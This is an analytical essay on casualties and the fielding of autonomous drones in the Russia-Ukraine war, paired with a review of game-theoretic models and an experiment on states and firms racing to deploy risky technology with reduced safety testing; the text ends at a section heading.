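In November 2026 hackers gave journalists a database of anonymised death records from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. Two independent Russian outlets, Mediazona and Meduza, counted at least 490,000 military deaths registered by the end of September (Mediazona, *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026). They checked the records against their own list of named dead, the probate registry and court rulings. Deaths can be registered long after they occur, especially when a soldier is missing, so the outlets estimate the true total at about 700,000.

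Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) compares this with other newsrooms' work on the same leak. The newsrooms found similar numbers of registered deaths, between 474,000 and 499,000, but their estimates of the full toll ranged from 611,000 to more than 720,000 because each had to model how many deaths officials had yet to register. The lowest estimate, by iStories, leaves out the more than 40,000 people whom courts had declared dead.

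Ukrainian losses are harder to establish. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in July 2026, before the leak, estimates 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian dead. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the number at around 50,000 that summer, lower than the 55,000 he had given in February, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Over 236,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*. That figure is almost certainly too low, because by January the volunteers of the UALosses project had already listed 87,000 Ukrainian dead and 85,900 missing by name, as Meduza reported.

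| Source | Up to | Russian dead | Ukrainian dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | June 2026 | 400,000–450,000 | 125,000–150,000 |
| Mediazona and Meduza | September 2026 | about 700,000 | no estimate |
| Zelensky | July 2026 | about 700,000 | about 50,000 |
| UALosses | January 2026 | no count | 87,000 named, plus 85,900 missing |

Russia has about 144 million people, and Ukraine had about 41 million before the invasion. By the CSIS figures, each country has lost roughly 3 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. The leaked records raise Russia's rate to about 4.9. If all the missing Ukrainians on the UALosses list are dead, Ukraine's rate was already about 4.2 in January. Relative to population, Ukrainians have thus put up with losses nearly as heavy as Russia's, as one would expect in a war of national survival.

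The two armies use their soldiers differently. According to CSIS, Russian headquarters often order small squads forward to draw fire, which reveals where the Ukrainians are. Ukraine typically avoids sending infantry on foot into the "kill zone", a strip about 20 to 40 kilometres wide that drones watch constantly. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered two or three casualties for every Ukrainian casualty during much of the war, and nearly eight in the first half of 2026.

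Russian losses have kept growing since. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) lists about 1.64 million dead, wounded and other losses, some 194,000 more than on 2 August, or about 51,000 a month. Ukraine has an obvious incentive to overstate Russian losses, but an explanation from its 1st Azov Corps, reported in Rushton's *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (2026), fits the higher numbers. The corps says a Russian commander with a deadline "loses the ability to stop an unsuccessful attack".

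### How Russia replaces its soldiers

Russia mostly recruits soldiers by paying them. In July 2024 the city of Moscow offered recruits a signing payment of 1.9 million roubles, about $22,000, on top of federal money and high wages. The Russian dead identified by name include more than 88,600 volunteers, 26,600 men recruited from prisons and 20,000 mobilised reservists (Basmat, 2026, *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*). Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia had sent up to 180,000 convicts to fight by late 2024, according to TVP World.

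The money attracts more men from poor regions. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, reports that residents of Tyva, Buryatia and the Altai Republic die in the war 20 to 30 times more often than Muscovites. Influential families in the capital therefore have less reason to complain about the losses.

The Russian state also hides how many of its soldiers have died. Since March 2022, Russians have risked up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. The defence ministry last announced a death toll in September 2022, when it admitted to 5,937. Rosstat stopped publishing mortality data in mid-2025, according to Mediazona.

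When the Kremlin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, several hundred thousand Russians left the country. Paying volunteers avoids some of that political damage but costs money, and the supply of volunteers is limited. Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1406* puts Russian losses in 2025 at 410,000, against 406,000 recruits. For 2026, CSIS estimates 30,000 to 34,000 casualties a month and only about 27,000 recruits, which gives Russia, too, a reason to replace soldiers with machines.

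### Why Ukraine wants machines

Ukraine is short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Ukraine lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024, and in January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave.

A shortage of soldiers is different from a reluctance to lose them. A small country can run out of infantry even if its public would accept any number of deaths. In Ukraine the two overlap, because men who evade the draft or desert are often trying not to die. Opinion polls on support for the war would not measure this kind of casualty sensitivity. Whether the cause is shortage or reluctance, each remaining soldier becomes more valuable to the army, which gives it more reason both to field machines early and to make sure they don't kill their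 own side.

Ukrainian officials say they want to save soldiers' lives. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a programme to reduce soldiers' direct involvement in fighting while making the army more effective. In September 2026 Fedorov, by then out of office, launched an "Army of Robots". His goals are to have a humanoid robot in combat within six months and to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). A humanoid robot would be poorly suited to some tasks, such as crossing a minefield.

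### What the armies have fielded

#### Automated final guidance

In the most common kind of autonomy, a pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone then flies itself towards it. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukrainian drones already fly the last few hundred metres this way. Pilots are most likely to lose the video feed over that distance, because jammers protect the target and the drone drops too low for a good signal.

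Breaking Defense (2025) reports a think tank's finding that Ukraine raised drones' odds of hitting "three- or four-fold" by retraining publicly available AI models on combat footage. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% of its sorties hit the intended target, or 20% to 30% counting missions abandoned before take-off. The reported gain can't apply to every crew, because a team that hits 43% of the time can't triple its success rate. The software must have helped most where jamming was heavy or pilots were inexperienced.

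#### Drones that find their own targets

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that drones on both sides still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. This is now out of date, at least for Ukraine. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes autonomous attack drones pounding Russian supply lines.

The clearest example is the Hornet, a one-way attack drone that costs about $6,000. According to CSIS, its software analyses live video by day and night, identifies Russian targets, recognises decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, and guides the final dive. A defence source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* said Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets over three months in the summer of 2026, or about 110 a day.

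Ukraine certainly uses the Hornet on a large scale. CSIS describes the drone's function for telling targets from decoys but gives no error rate. CSIS also does not make clear whether a person approves each target, and the Hornet is an autonomous weapon only on flights where nobody does.

Soldiers' accounts suggest that practice varies. Martyshchenko (2026), writing for Radio Svoboda, quotes a soldier who marvels that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a box around it before he notices anything. A person is still watching the screen, but can hardly check the machine's choice without being able to see the target.

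A developer told WhoWhatWhy in 2025 that his system could already tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told the BBC that a soldier will one day press a button in an app and the drone will find the target, attack it and assess the damage.

#### Russian systems

Russia's programme is real but harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from wreckage. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a small Russian attack drone, the V2U, and reported that it could search for and select targets using an Nvidia computer module. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says Russia has built AI into some of the drones that attack Ukrainian cities. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned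 systems and found that American companies had supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. A powerful processor in the wreckage shows that a drone could have run targeting software, but not how often it chose a target by itself or whether it chose well.

By October 2026, both Russia and Ukraine were using AI-powered drones, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), and Zelensky was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

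#### Ground robots and swarms

*Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, from the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, gives the defence ministry's count of more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in 2026. If each trip would otherwise have exposed two soldiers to a 1 in 500 chance of death, the robots would have saved about 800 lives. Most of these machines are closer to remote-controlled carts than to autonomous weapons. Russia has them too, and Ukraine says it has destroyed 3,220 Russian unmanned ground vehicles.

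Robots have also taken part in attacks. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported carrying out an assault near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and aerial drones, which people controlled remotely.

Swarms are rarer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. After a person authorised the attack, the drones themselves determined which would strike and when. A group of three drones is much easier to test than a group of a hundred, because the drones can interfere with each other in far fewer ways.

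### How a new drone reaches a Ukrainian unit

A drone developer usually starts with Brave1, a Ukrainian government office for defence technology that opened in 2023. Its experts assess the design and may offer a grant. The developer then demonstrates the drone on a range and lends prototypes to a unit at the front, whose pilots try them in combat and send back complaints.

The next step is codification, in which the defence ministry reviews the drone's documents and trial results, gives it a stock number and approves it for use. The state can then buy it. Before the invasion, trials for a new weapon could take years, but the ministry has since shortened the procedure for drones. Charities also buy drones for units directly, so a model can reach the front before the ministry has approved it.

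Ukraine's government buys many approved drones centrally, but units also choose their own. They have procurement budgets and can spend points earned for confirmed hits on equipment in an online shop. According to Army Technology, some 900 Ukrainian drone builders compete for these orders.

Finally, combat produces data that managers and developers can use. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* quotes Fedorov as saying that drone video had confirmed every hit in the 2025 totals and that the data could guide management decisions. Developers use combat footage to retrain their models, then send out new software.

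Much of Ukraine's operational testing therefore happens in battle, mostly after formal approval. Customers do part of the testing office's job, since a company whose drones keep crashing will lose its orders. This catches common failures but often misses rare ones. Suppose one flight in a thousand ends in an attack on friendly troops. A brigade that flies 300 of these drones would have only a 26% chance of seeing this happen at least once, and may go on recommending the drone to neighbouring brigades.

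### The Russian path

Russia's defence ministry runs state trials before it formally adopts a weapon, but volunteers and small workshops also supply units directly. One such workshop, in Novgorod, developed a drone that its pilot controls through a long optical fibre. Russian troops used it in the Kursk region in August 2024, and Ukraine soon copied the idea.

In 2024 Russia's defence ministry also created Rubikon, a centre that develops drone tactics, tests equipment, trains other units and fights. CSIS credits it with effective attacks on Ukrainian drone operators and supply lines. Rubikon can presumably connect engineers with soldiers as closely as Brave1 does, but with more central control. Outsiders can't compare how long the two countries test their autonomous drones, because the Russian ministry publishes no trial standards or results and Ukraine publishes too little.

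### Failures, friendly fire and civilians

Most documented failures have wasted a machine. Jajcay's team missed more than half the time even when its drones took off. Army Technology notes that some drones find no suitable target. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down Russia's own S-70 Okhotnik, a large and expensive prototype combat drone, over Ukrainian-held territory. The drone's controllers had apparently lost command of it, and Ukraine recovered the wreckage.

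Neither army publishes a count of friendly-fire attacks by drones that choose their own targets. Both have strong reasons to keep such accidents quiet, so the lack of reports is poor evidence that the accidents are rare. But the way these weapons have spread may have limited the number. A pilot who marks a target for automated guidance has already looked at it, and the Hornet is used far behind Russian lines, where there are few Ukrainian soldiers to hit.

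The Hornet's targets include vehicles on supply roads through occupied Ukraine, such as the highway from Rostov to Crimea. The Institute for the Study of War reported in July 2026 that Russian military bloggers had contradicted official assurances that the highway was safe from Ukrainian mid-range drones. Ukrainian civilians also drive on such roads. Software that can distinguish a truck from a decoy may still be unable to distinguish a military van from a civilian one, and no published figures show how often it makes this mistake.

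UN monitors recorded more than 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025, according to TRT World, more than in any year except 2022. Civilian casualties reportedly reached a record in June 2026, which the Institute for the Study of War linked to Russia's long-range attacks on cities. These totals do not separate autonomous weapons from other missiles and drones, and autonomy may have little to do with many of the deaths. In 2025 UN investigators found that Russian drone pilots had deliberately hunted civilians around the city of Kherson. The pilots could see their victims, so more testing of the drones would not have prevented these deaths.

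### Combat as a test

War gives testers more trials of a weapon than a range can. If the Hornet's developers update its software once a month, Ukraine launches more than 3,000 of each version. If none of those fails dangerously, that is enough to put the rate of dangerous failures below 0.1%. An army running five range trials a day would need about 20 months to do the same.

Fedorov's videos confirm hits, but estimating the failure rate also requires a record of every miss and every strike on a wrong target. The recordings are probably worst where they matter most, because the jamming that makes automated guidance necessary can also cut off the video. Units also earn points for hits, so they have little reason to document an attack on the wrong vehicle.

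Combat results also go out of date quickly, so results from the spring are weak evidence of how well drones will work by winter. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes the pace of change, and Army Technology quotes an estimate that countermeasures can make even the best drones useless within weeks.

There is also an ethical difference, because the people on the road to Crimea did not agree to take part in a trial. Ukrainians have begun to debate this publicly. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* discusses how a country fighting to survive should balance that aim against ethics.

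### Why both armies hurried

Both armies fielded automated guidance while it was still unreliable. Jamming explains this more than tolerance for losses does, because both armies depend on drones and jamming makes ordinary drones miss. If tolerance for losses were the main cause, Ukraine, which is less tolerant of them, would have held back or followed reluctantly, but it did neither.

Jamming also explains which kinds of autonomy spread. Radio jamming doesn't affect a drone controlled through an optical fibre, so over short distances fibre is an alternative to automated guidance. Fibre is much less practical for a drone that flies 150 kilometres, which must either keep a satellite link or steer itself. Rubikon used Starlink satellite terminals to control some long-range drones until SpaceX limited Russian access in early 2026. That restriction gives Russia a stronger reason to automate them,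 unrelated to its tolerance for losses.

Ukraine seems to have gone further than Russia by late 2026, with its Hornets and its fleet of ground robots. Part of the difference may be publicity, since Ukraine advertises its robots to attract foreign money and Russia has less reason to. To the extent that the lead is real, the wish to save soldiers explains the ground robots better than it explains the Hornet. A robot that carries ammunition to a trench does a job that would otherwise put a soldier in the kill zone. A Hornet attacks trucks far beyond the reach of infantry, so it seldom takes a soldier's place.

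A supply robot that breaks down leaves troops waiting for ammunition, but a Hornet that misidentifies a vehicle may kill civilians. The evidence that concern for soldiers speeds up fielding is therefore strongest for machines whose failures do the least harm to bystanders, and weak for the weapons that need the most testing.

Industry and foreign help could also account for much of Ukraine's lead. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 were making 4.5 million small attack drones. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes the role of two American companies, Palantir and Perennial Autonomy. Palantir is a data firm, and Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet. A country with the same fear of casualties but no such partners might not have fielded a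 comparable weapon.

The improved casualty ratio also doesn't prove that autonomy saves lives. CSIS credits drones, including AI-enabled ones, with a large part of the change. An analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, gives more of the credit to Ukraine's better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. If the analyst is right, Ukraine might have saved many of the same soldiers with remotely piloted drones.

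No evidence from the war supports the claim that the more loss-tolerant army fields autonomous weapons first. Researchers can't tell which army tests less, because neither has released the dates and results of its trials. They could learn a good deal from a record of when each drone model's prototype first flew, when a unit first used the model in combat, and how many flights took place in between.

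Countries at peace are already interested in the results. US Marines demonstrated a Hornet on a range in California on 28 July 2026, when Ukraine was launching about a hundred a day. A buyer can study thousands of combat flights that it could never have staged. But another army's experience doesn't cover the ways the buyer's own forces differ, as the US Navy found when it put an Israeli drone aboard a battleship.

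## Models of states racing to deploy a risky technology

Outsiders can seldom observe a government lowering its testing standards because a rival has lowered its own, so researchers have studied races to the bottom mostly with mathematical models, and recently with an experiment. The models usually concern technology far more powerful than a drone, such as an AI that would give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. They are still useful for studying weapons because they show what would have to be true for one state's tolerance of losses to lower another state's testing standards.

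### Performance as capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the best performance wins and deploys its AI. If the winner's safety is s, the AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team.

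A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two states that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the laggard lets the leader win with safety s, it gets 1 − e when the technology works and nothing when it fails, so s(1 − e) on average. To overtake the leader instead, the laggard must make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It then wins and gets about s − D on average. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

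s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.9, the leader's safety level is 0.33 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

The 67% depends on arbitrary units of capability, so it is not a forecast. The formula is useful for showing what affects safety. Doubling the lead or halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum of 1. If the two states are exactly level in capability, both abandon all precautions.

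Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If two teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67% when both teams know both capabilities. A team that learns it has a close rival has a strong reason to skimp on safety, and the leader must respond.

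#### Adding luck

In this model the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker performer a chance by using a logistic contest. If the two states' performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose performance is 0.3 higher wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the leader's safety is again min(1, D/e).

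When m is low, a state has little reason to cut its precautions, because doing so barely improves its chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The Americans went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some of their physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example is imperfect, because publishing results is a sign of openness rather than safety, and because the war had also become more desperate.

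Decisiveness (m) also changes the effect of information. In simulations with enmity of 0.9, states that knew each other's capabilities took more risk than states that knew only their own when m was above about 6, and less risk when m was lower. A state that knows it is far behind gives up, while one that knows the race is close cuts corners on safety. The second effect outweighs the first when small leads are decisive.

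### A rival that minds disaster less

So far, both states in the model have feared disaster equally, but the common claim is about states that fear it to different degrees. A short extension of the formula, which is not in either paper, allows for this difference.

Let the laggard value disaster at −d instead of 0. A large d means that the government dreads a disaster, and d = 0 gives the original model. If the laggard waits, it gets s(1 − e) − (1 − s)d on average. If it undercuts the leader, it gets (s − D) − (1 − s + D)d. Subtracting the first from the second gives

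gain from undercutting = s × e − D(1 + d).

The first term is what the laggard gains by being the winner when the technology works. The second is the price. Undercutting makes a disaster more likely by D, and each disaster replaces a success worth 1 with a loss of d. The laggard therefore undercuts whenever the leader's safety exceeds D(1 + d)/e, and the leader can afford only

min(1, D(1 + d)/e).

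With D = 0.3 and e = 0.9, the leader's safety is 0.33 if d is 0, 0.67 if d is 1, and 1 if d is 2. If the laggard doesn't much mind disaster, the leader's precautions can be only a third as good as they could be against a very cautious laggard.

The formula does not include the leader's own caution. A leader that dreads disaster would like more safety, but if it goes above the limit, it loses to a rival with even less. This supports the step in the common claim where cautious states respond by testing less, and it means they may test less however much they value their soldiers.

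In this model, the formula also implies that the danger comes from loss tolerance in the state that is behind, which people who make the common claim rarely mention. If the loss-tolerant state is ahead of the cautious one, it can take many precautions and still stay ahead. It will do so, because even a government that can absorb a disaster would rather have a success.

Casualty aversion can also raise enmity. If an autonomous weapon would replace infantry, a government that cares about its infantry has more to lose by coming second. For example, a laggard with d = 0 and e = 0.45 might come to care more about its soldiers, raising d to 1 and e to 0.9. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.67 both before and after, because the laggard's greater fear of the weapon's failures offsets its greater desire for the weapon. The race would have become safer if e had risen by less, and more dangerous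 if d had risen by less.

#### If the leader can commit itself

The leader's caution makes no difference because both states choose at the same time. It would matter if the leader could announce a standard first and convince its rival that it would keep to that standard.

Suppose the leader values disaster at −1 and the laggard values it at 0, with the same lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9. If the leader races, it wins with safety 0.33, and its expected payoff is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33. If it insists on complete safety, the laggard wins with safety of about 0.7. The leader then gets 0.1 when the laggard's technology works and −1 when it fails, or −0.23 on average. This leader would therefore rather lose to a fairly careful rival than win with few precautions. A law that forbids a government to skip tests could commit it to complete safety in this way, provided the rival believes the law will hold.

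#### Democracies against autocracies

In an extension of their model to regime type, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies give more weight to avoiding disaster than autocracies do, citing research that found democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. They then let this weight vary between states and prove that expected safety rises, or at least doesn't fall, when the average weight goes up. They conclude that a democracy will choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

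This result agrees with the formula above on the direction of the effect. But the proof concerns the average harm from a disaster across states, so it doesn't show whether the leader's or the laggard's attitude matters more. Only the laggard's attitude matters in the extreme case where the better performer always wins and capabilities are public.

Both results assume a difference in tolerance and derive its consequences, so they are not evidence that the difference exists or that it correlates with regime type. Russia took care to keep its losses low in Syria, and rich countries tend to lose fewer soldiers. Both facts are reasons to doubt that autocracies always have a low d.

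### Deploying now or waiting to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022), examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. Models in which a state chooses its safety level only once leave out the option to wait and learn more.

Whether a longer lead makes the race safer depends on the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly near the leader, it gambles on a version of the technology that it doesn't yet understand. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. A cautious state therefore can't assume that a longer lead is always safer, since a modest lead over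 a bitter and capable rival may be worse than no lead.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, the tendency to take bigger risks when precautions improve. In a made-up example, a state has a simple drone with a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a more powerful one with a 20% chance. It would accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk for the more powerful drone, so it fields the simple one. Engineers then reduce the powerful drone's risk to 8%. The state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 8%. If the engineers had reduced the risk to 0.5%, the switch would have lowered the chance of disaster.

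Better testing might persuade a cautious ministry to field an autonomous weapon that it would otherwise have left in the laboratory, even if the tests find only half of the weapon's dangerous faults. This effect arises when states are holding back their riskiest technology. It matters less for an army that was going to use the weapon anyway, as both armies in Ukraine were.

### Who suffers the disaster

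*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes conditions in which fear of disaster restrains no state, whereas the formula for unequal tolerance assumes that it holds back the lagging state.

Two states can each deploy a technology worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π and otherwise causes harm H to both. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

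- for the first state, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)H − I
- for the second state, SπV − (1 − π)H

A state hurries when going first is worth more than going second. Since the term with H is the same in both payoffs, it disappears from the comparison, and a state will deploy as soon as V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

If π is 0.8, I is 8 and the second state gets nothing, both states want to go first once the technology is worth more than 10, whether the harm from a disaster is 1 or a million. With a harm of 100, a state with no rival would wait until the technology was worth 35. When the technology is worth between 10 and 35, each state deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the harm increases.

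Tan's model and the earlier formula give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the effect of haste. In the formula, the laggard makes a disaster more likely by overtaking, so a laggard that fears disaster holds back. In Tan's model, the chance of disaster is the same whoever goes first, so waiting doesn't protect a state. Fear of a shared disaster will therefore restrain a government only if it believes its own haste adds to the danger.

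#### Friendly fire as a private cost

Tan finds that a cost that falls only on the deploying state does restrain it. If that state bears an extra cost L when the technology fails, the threshold rises to (I + (1 − π)L) / ((1 − 2S)π). With L at 50, the states in the example wait until the technology is worth 22.5 instead of 10. Tan has in mind a deposit that a regulator would demand in advance.

When an autonomous weapon kills soldiers of the army using it, that army already bears a private loss, and the size of L depends on how much the government cares about those deaths. Tan assumes that a disaster harms both states equally and leaves unequal harm to future research, but the formula suggests that a government that cares less about friendly-fire deaths will deploy earlier. This is some of the best theoretical support for the common claim, though it applies only to failures that hurt the state's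 own side.

The extension from the previous section can be changed in the same way. Let the laggard suffer d only when its own technology fails, and get 0 when the leader's fails. It then undercuts if the leader's safety exceeds (D(1 + d) + d)/(e + d). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9, the leader can afford the following:

| Laggard's cost of disaster (d) | Leader's safety if disaster harms both | Leader's safety if it harms only the state that deploys |
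|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A lagging state that fears killing its own soldiers is thus easier to deter from deploying than one that equally fears a shared disaster, such as a malfunction that starts a war. A state that doesn't deploy avoids killing its own soldiers this way but is still exposed to the shared disaster.

#### Rushing to keep a careless rival from going first

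Tan also considers a state that believes its own technology is safer than its rival's. Going first then has an added benefit, the "saviour premium", equal to the harm multiplied by the difference in safety, so the more harm a government fears, the stronger its reason to go first. If it thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6, and the harm is 100, the premium is 20. That exceeds the deployment cost of 8, so the government deploys even if the technology is otherwise worthless.

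American officials believe that Russia and China test less than they do, so one might expect them to reason this way. But the argument works only if the first state to deploy prevents the second from deploying at all. An AI that dominated the world might do that, but an American drone with excellent target recognition does not stop Russia from flying a badly tested one.

### When rivals slow down

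*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other slow down and respond in kind, which states in Tan's model can't do. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

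Profits grow with a firm's own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, a rate of disaster per unit of time. They get three results for firms that respond to the current state of the race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't keep each other to the pace of safety research.
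- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of what the other does is no longer an equilibrium, but slowing down together still is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half of full speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint then becomes possible at much smaller levels of danger, because a firm that keeps pace with safety research gives up little speed. For a military, this is an argument for more test ranges and better test methods, since faster testing would help it keep up with a careless rival and could also make a joint slowdown easier to sustain.

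Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. If a firm can hide a new system before deploying it, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, the firms can pace themselves only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model chose only once and couldn't punish a team that cheated. Visibility is more useful when rivals can respond to each other repeatedly. Armies hide their new weapons and Russia publishes no test results, so the conditions for restraint look poor.

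Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms that care only about profit, although they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China in AI. They note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about losses to society. They don't study rivals with different attitudes to disaster. An impatient firm gives less weight to dangers that grow later in the race, as would a government that expects to lose its war within months.

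### An experiment with a race

Models of these races assume that people calculate their choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a race in pairs, and analyses the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level.

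Choosing Unsafe put a player's own earnings at risk. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned, and the chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%.

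The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap, but they found no difference. Each person's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict who chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. That group differed significantly from the other two. The main text describes less Unsafe play at high risk, but one caption gives the opposite direction.

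Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants copied their opponents. After playing Safe themselves, participants had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. In the preregistered statistical model, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

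The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After a participant had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

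If the copying is real, it supports the idea that one competitor's low standard spreads to another. Risk attitudes didn't predict behaviour, which counts against the idea that the tolerant competitor starts the spread. But a person's willingness to gamble a few points is a poor proxy for a government's willingness to accept thousands of deaths. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Nobody outside the pair could get hurt, so the experiment leaves out the civilians who suffer from many weapon failures.

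In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from one another, and their choices could change when the researchers presented identical rules in another way, so they can't yet replace human players.

### How well weapons fit the models

#### Small prizes and small leads

An army that gets a better drone first rarely wins everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this point about fighter jets and tanks. A state that comes second in developing the next generation is only slightly worse off, so it has little reason to cut corners on safety, even against a bitter enemy. They call this low enmity (e) because losing the race does the state little harm. If e is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety.

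However, safety depends on the ratio of the lead, D, to enmity, e. Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drones within months, which makes coming second less harmful but also keeps leads short. If the lead and enmity both fall to a tenth of their earlier values, to 0.03 and 0.09, the leader's safety is still 0.33. Drones therefore allow more safety than an all-conquering AI only if copying reduces the harm of losing by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

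Even a small advantage can also seem vital to an army that is being overrun. A government fighting for national survival may treat each new weapon as if the war depended on it, and enmity is then high regardless of the weapon's value in peacetime.

#### Reliability is part of performance

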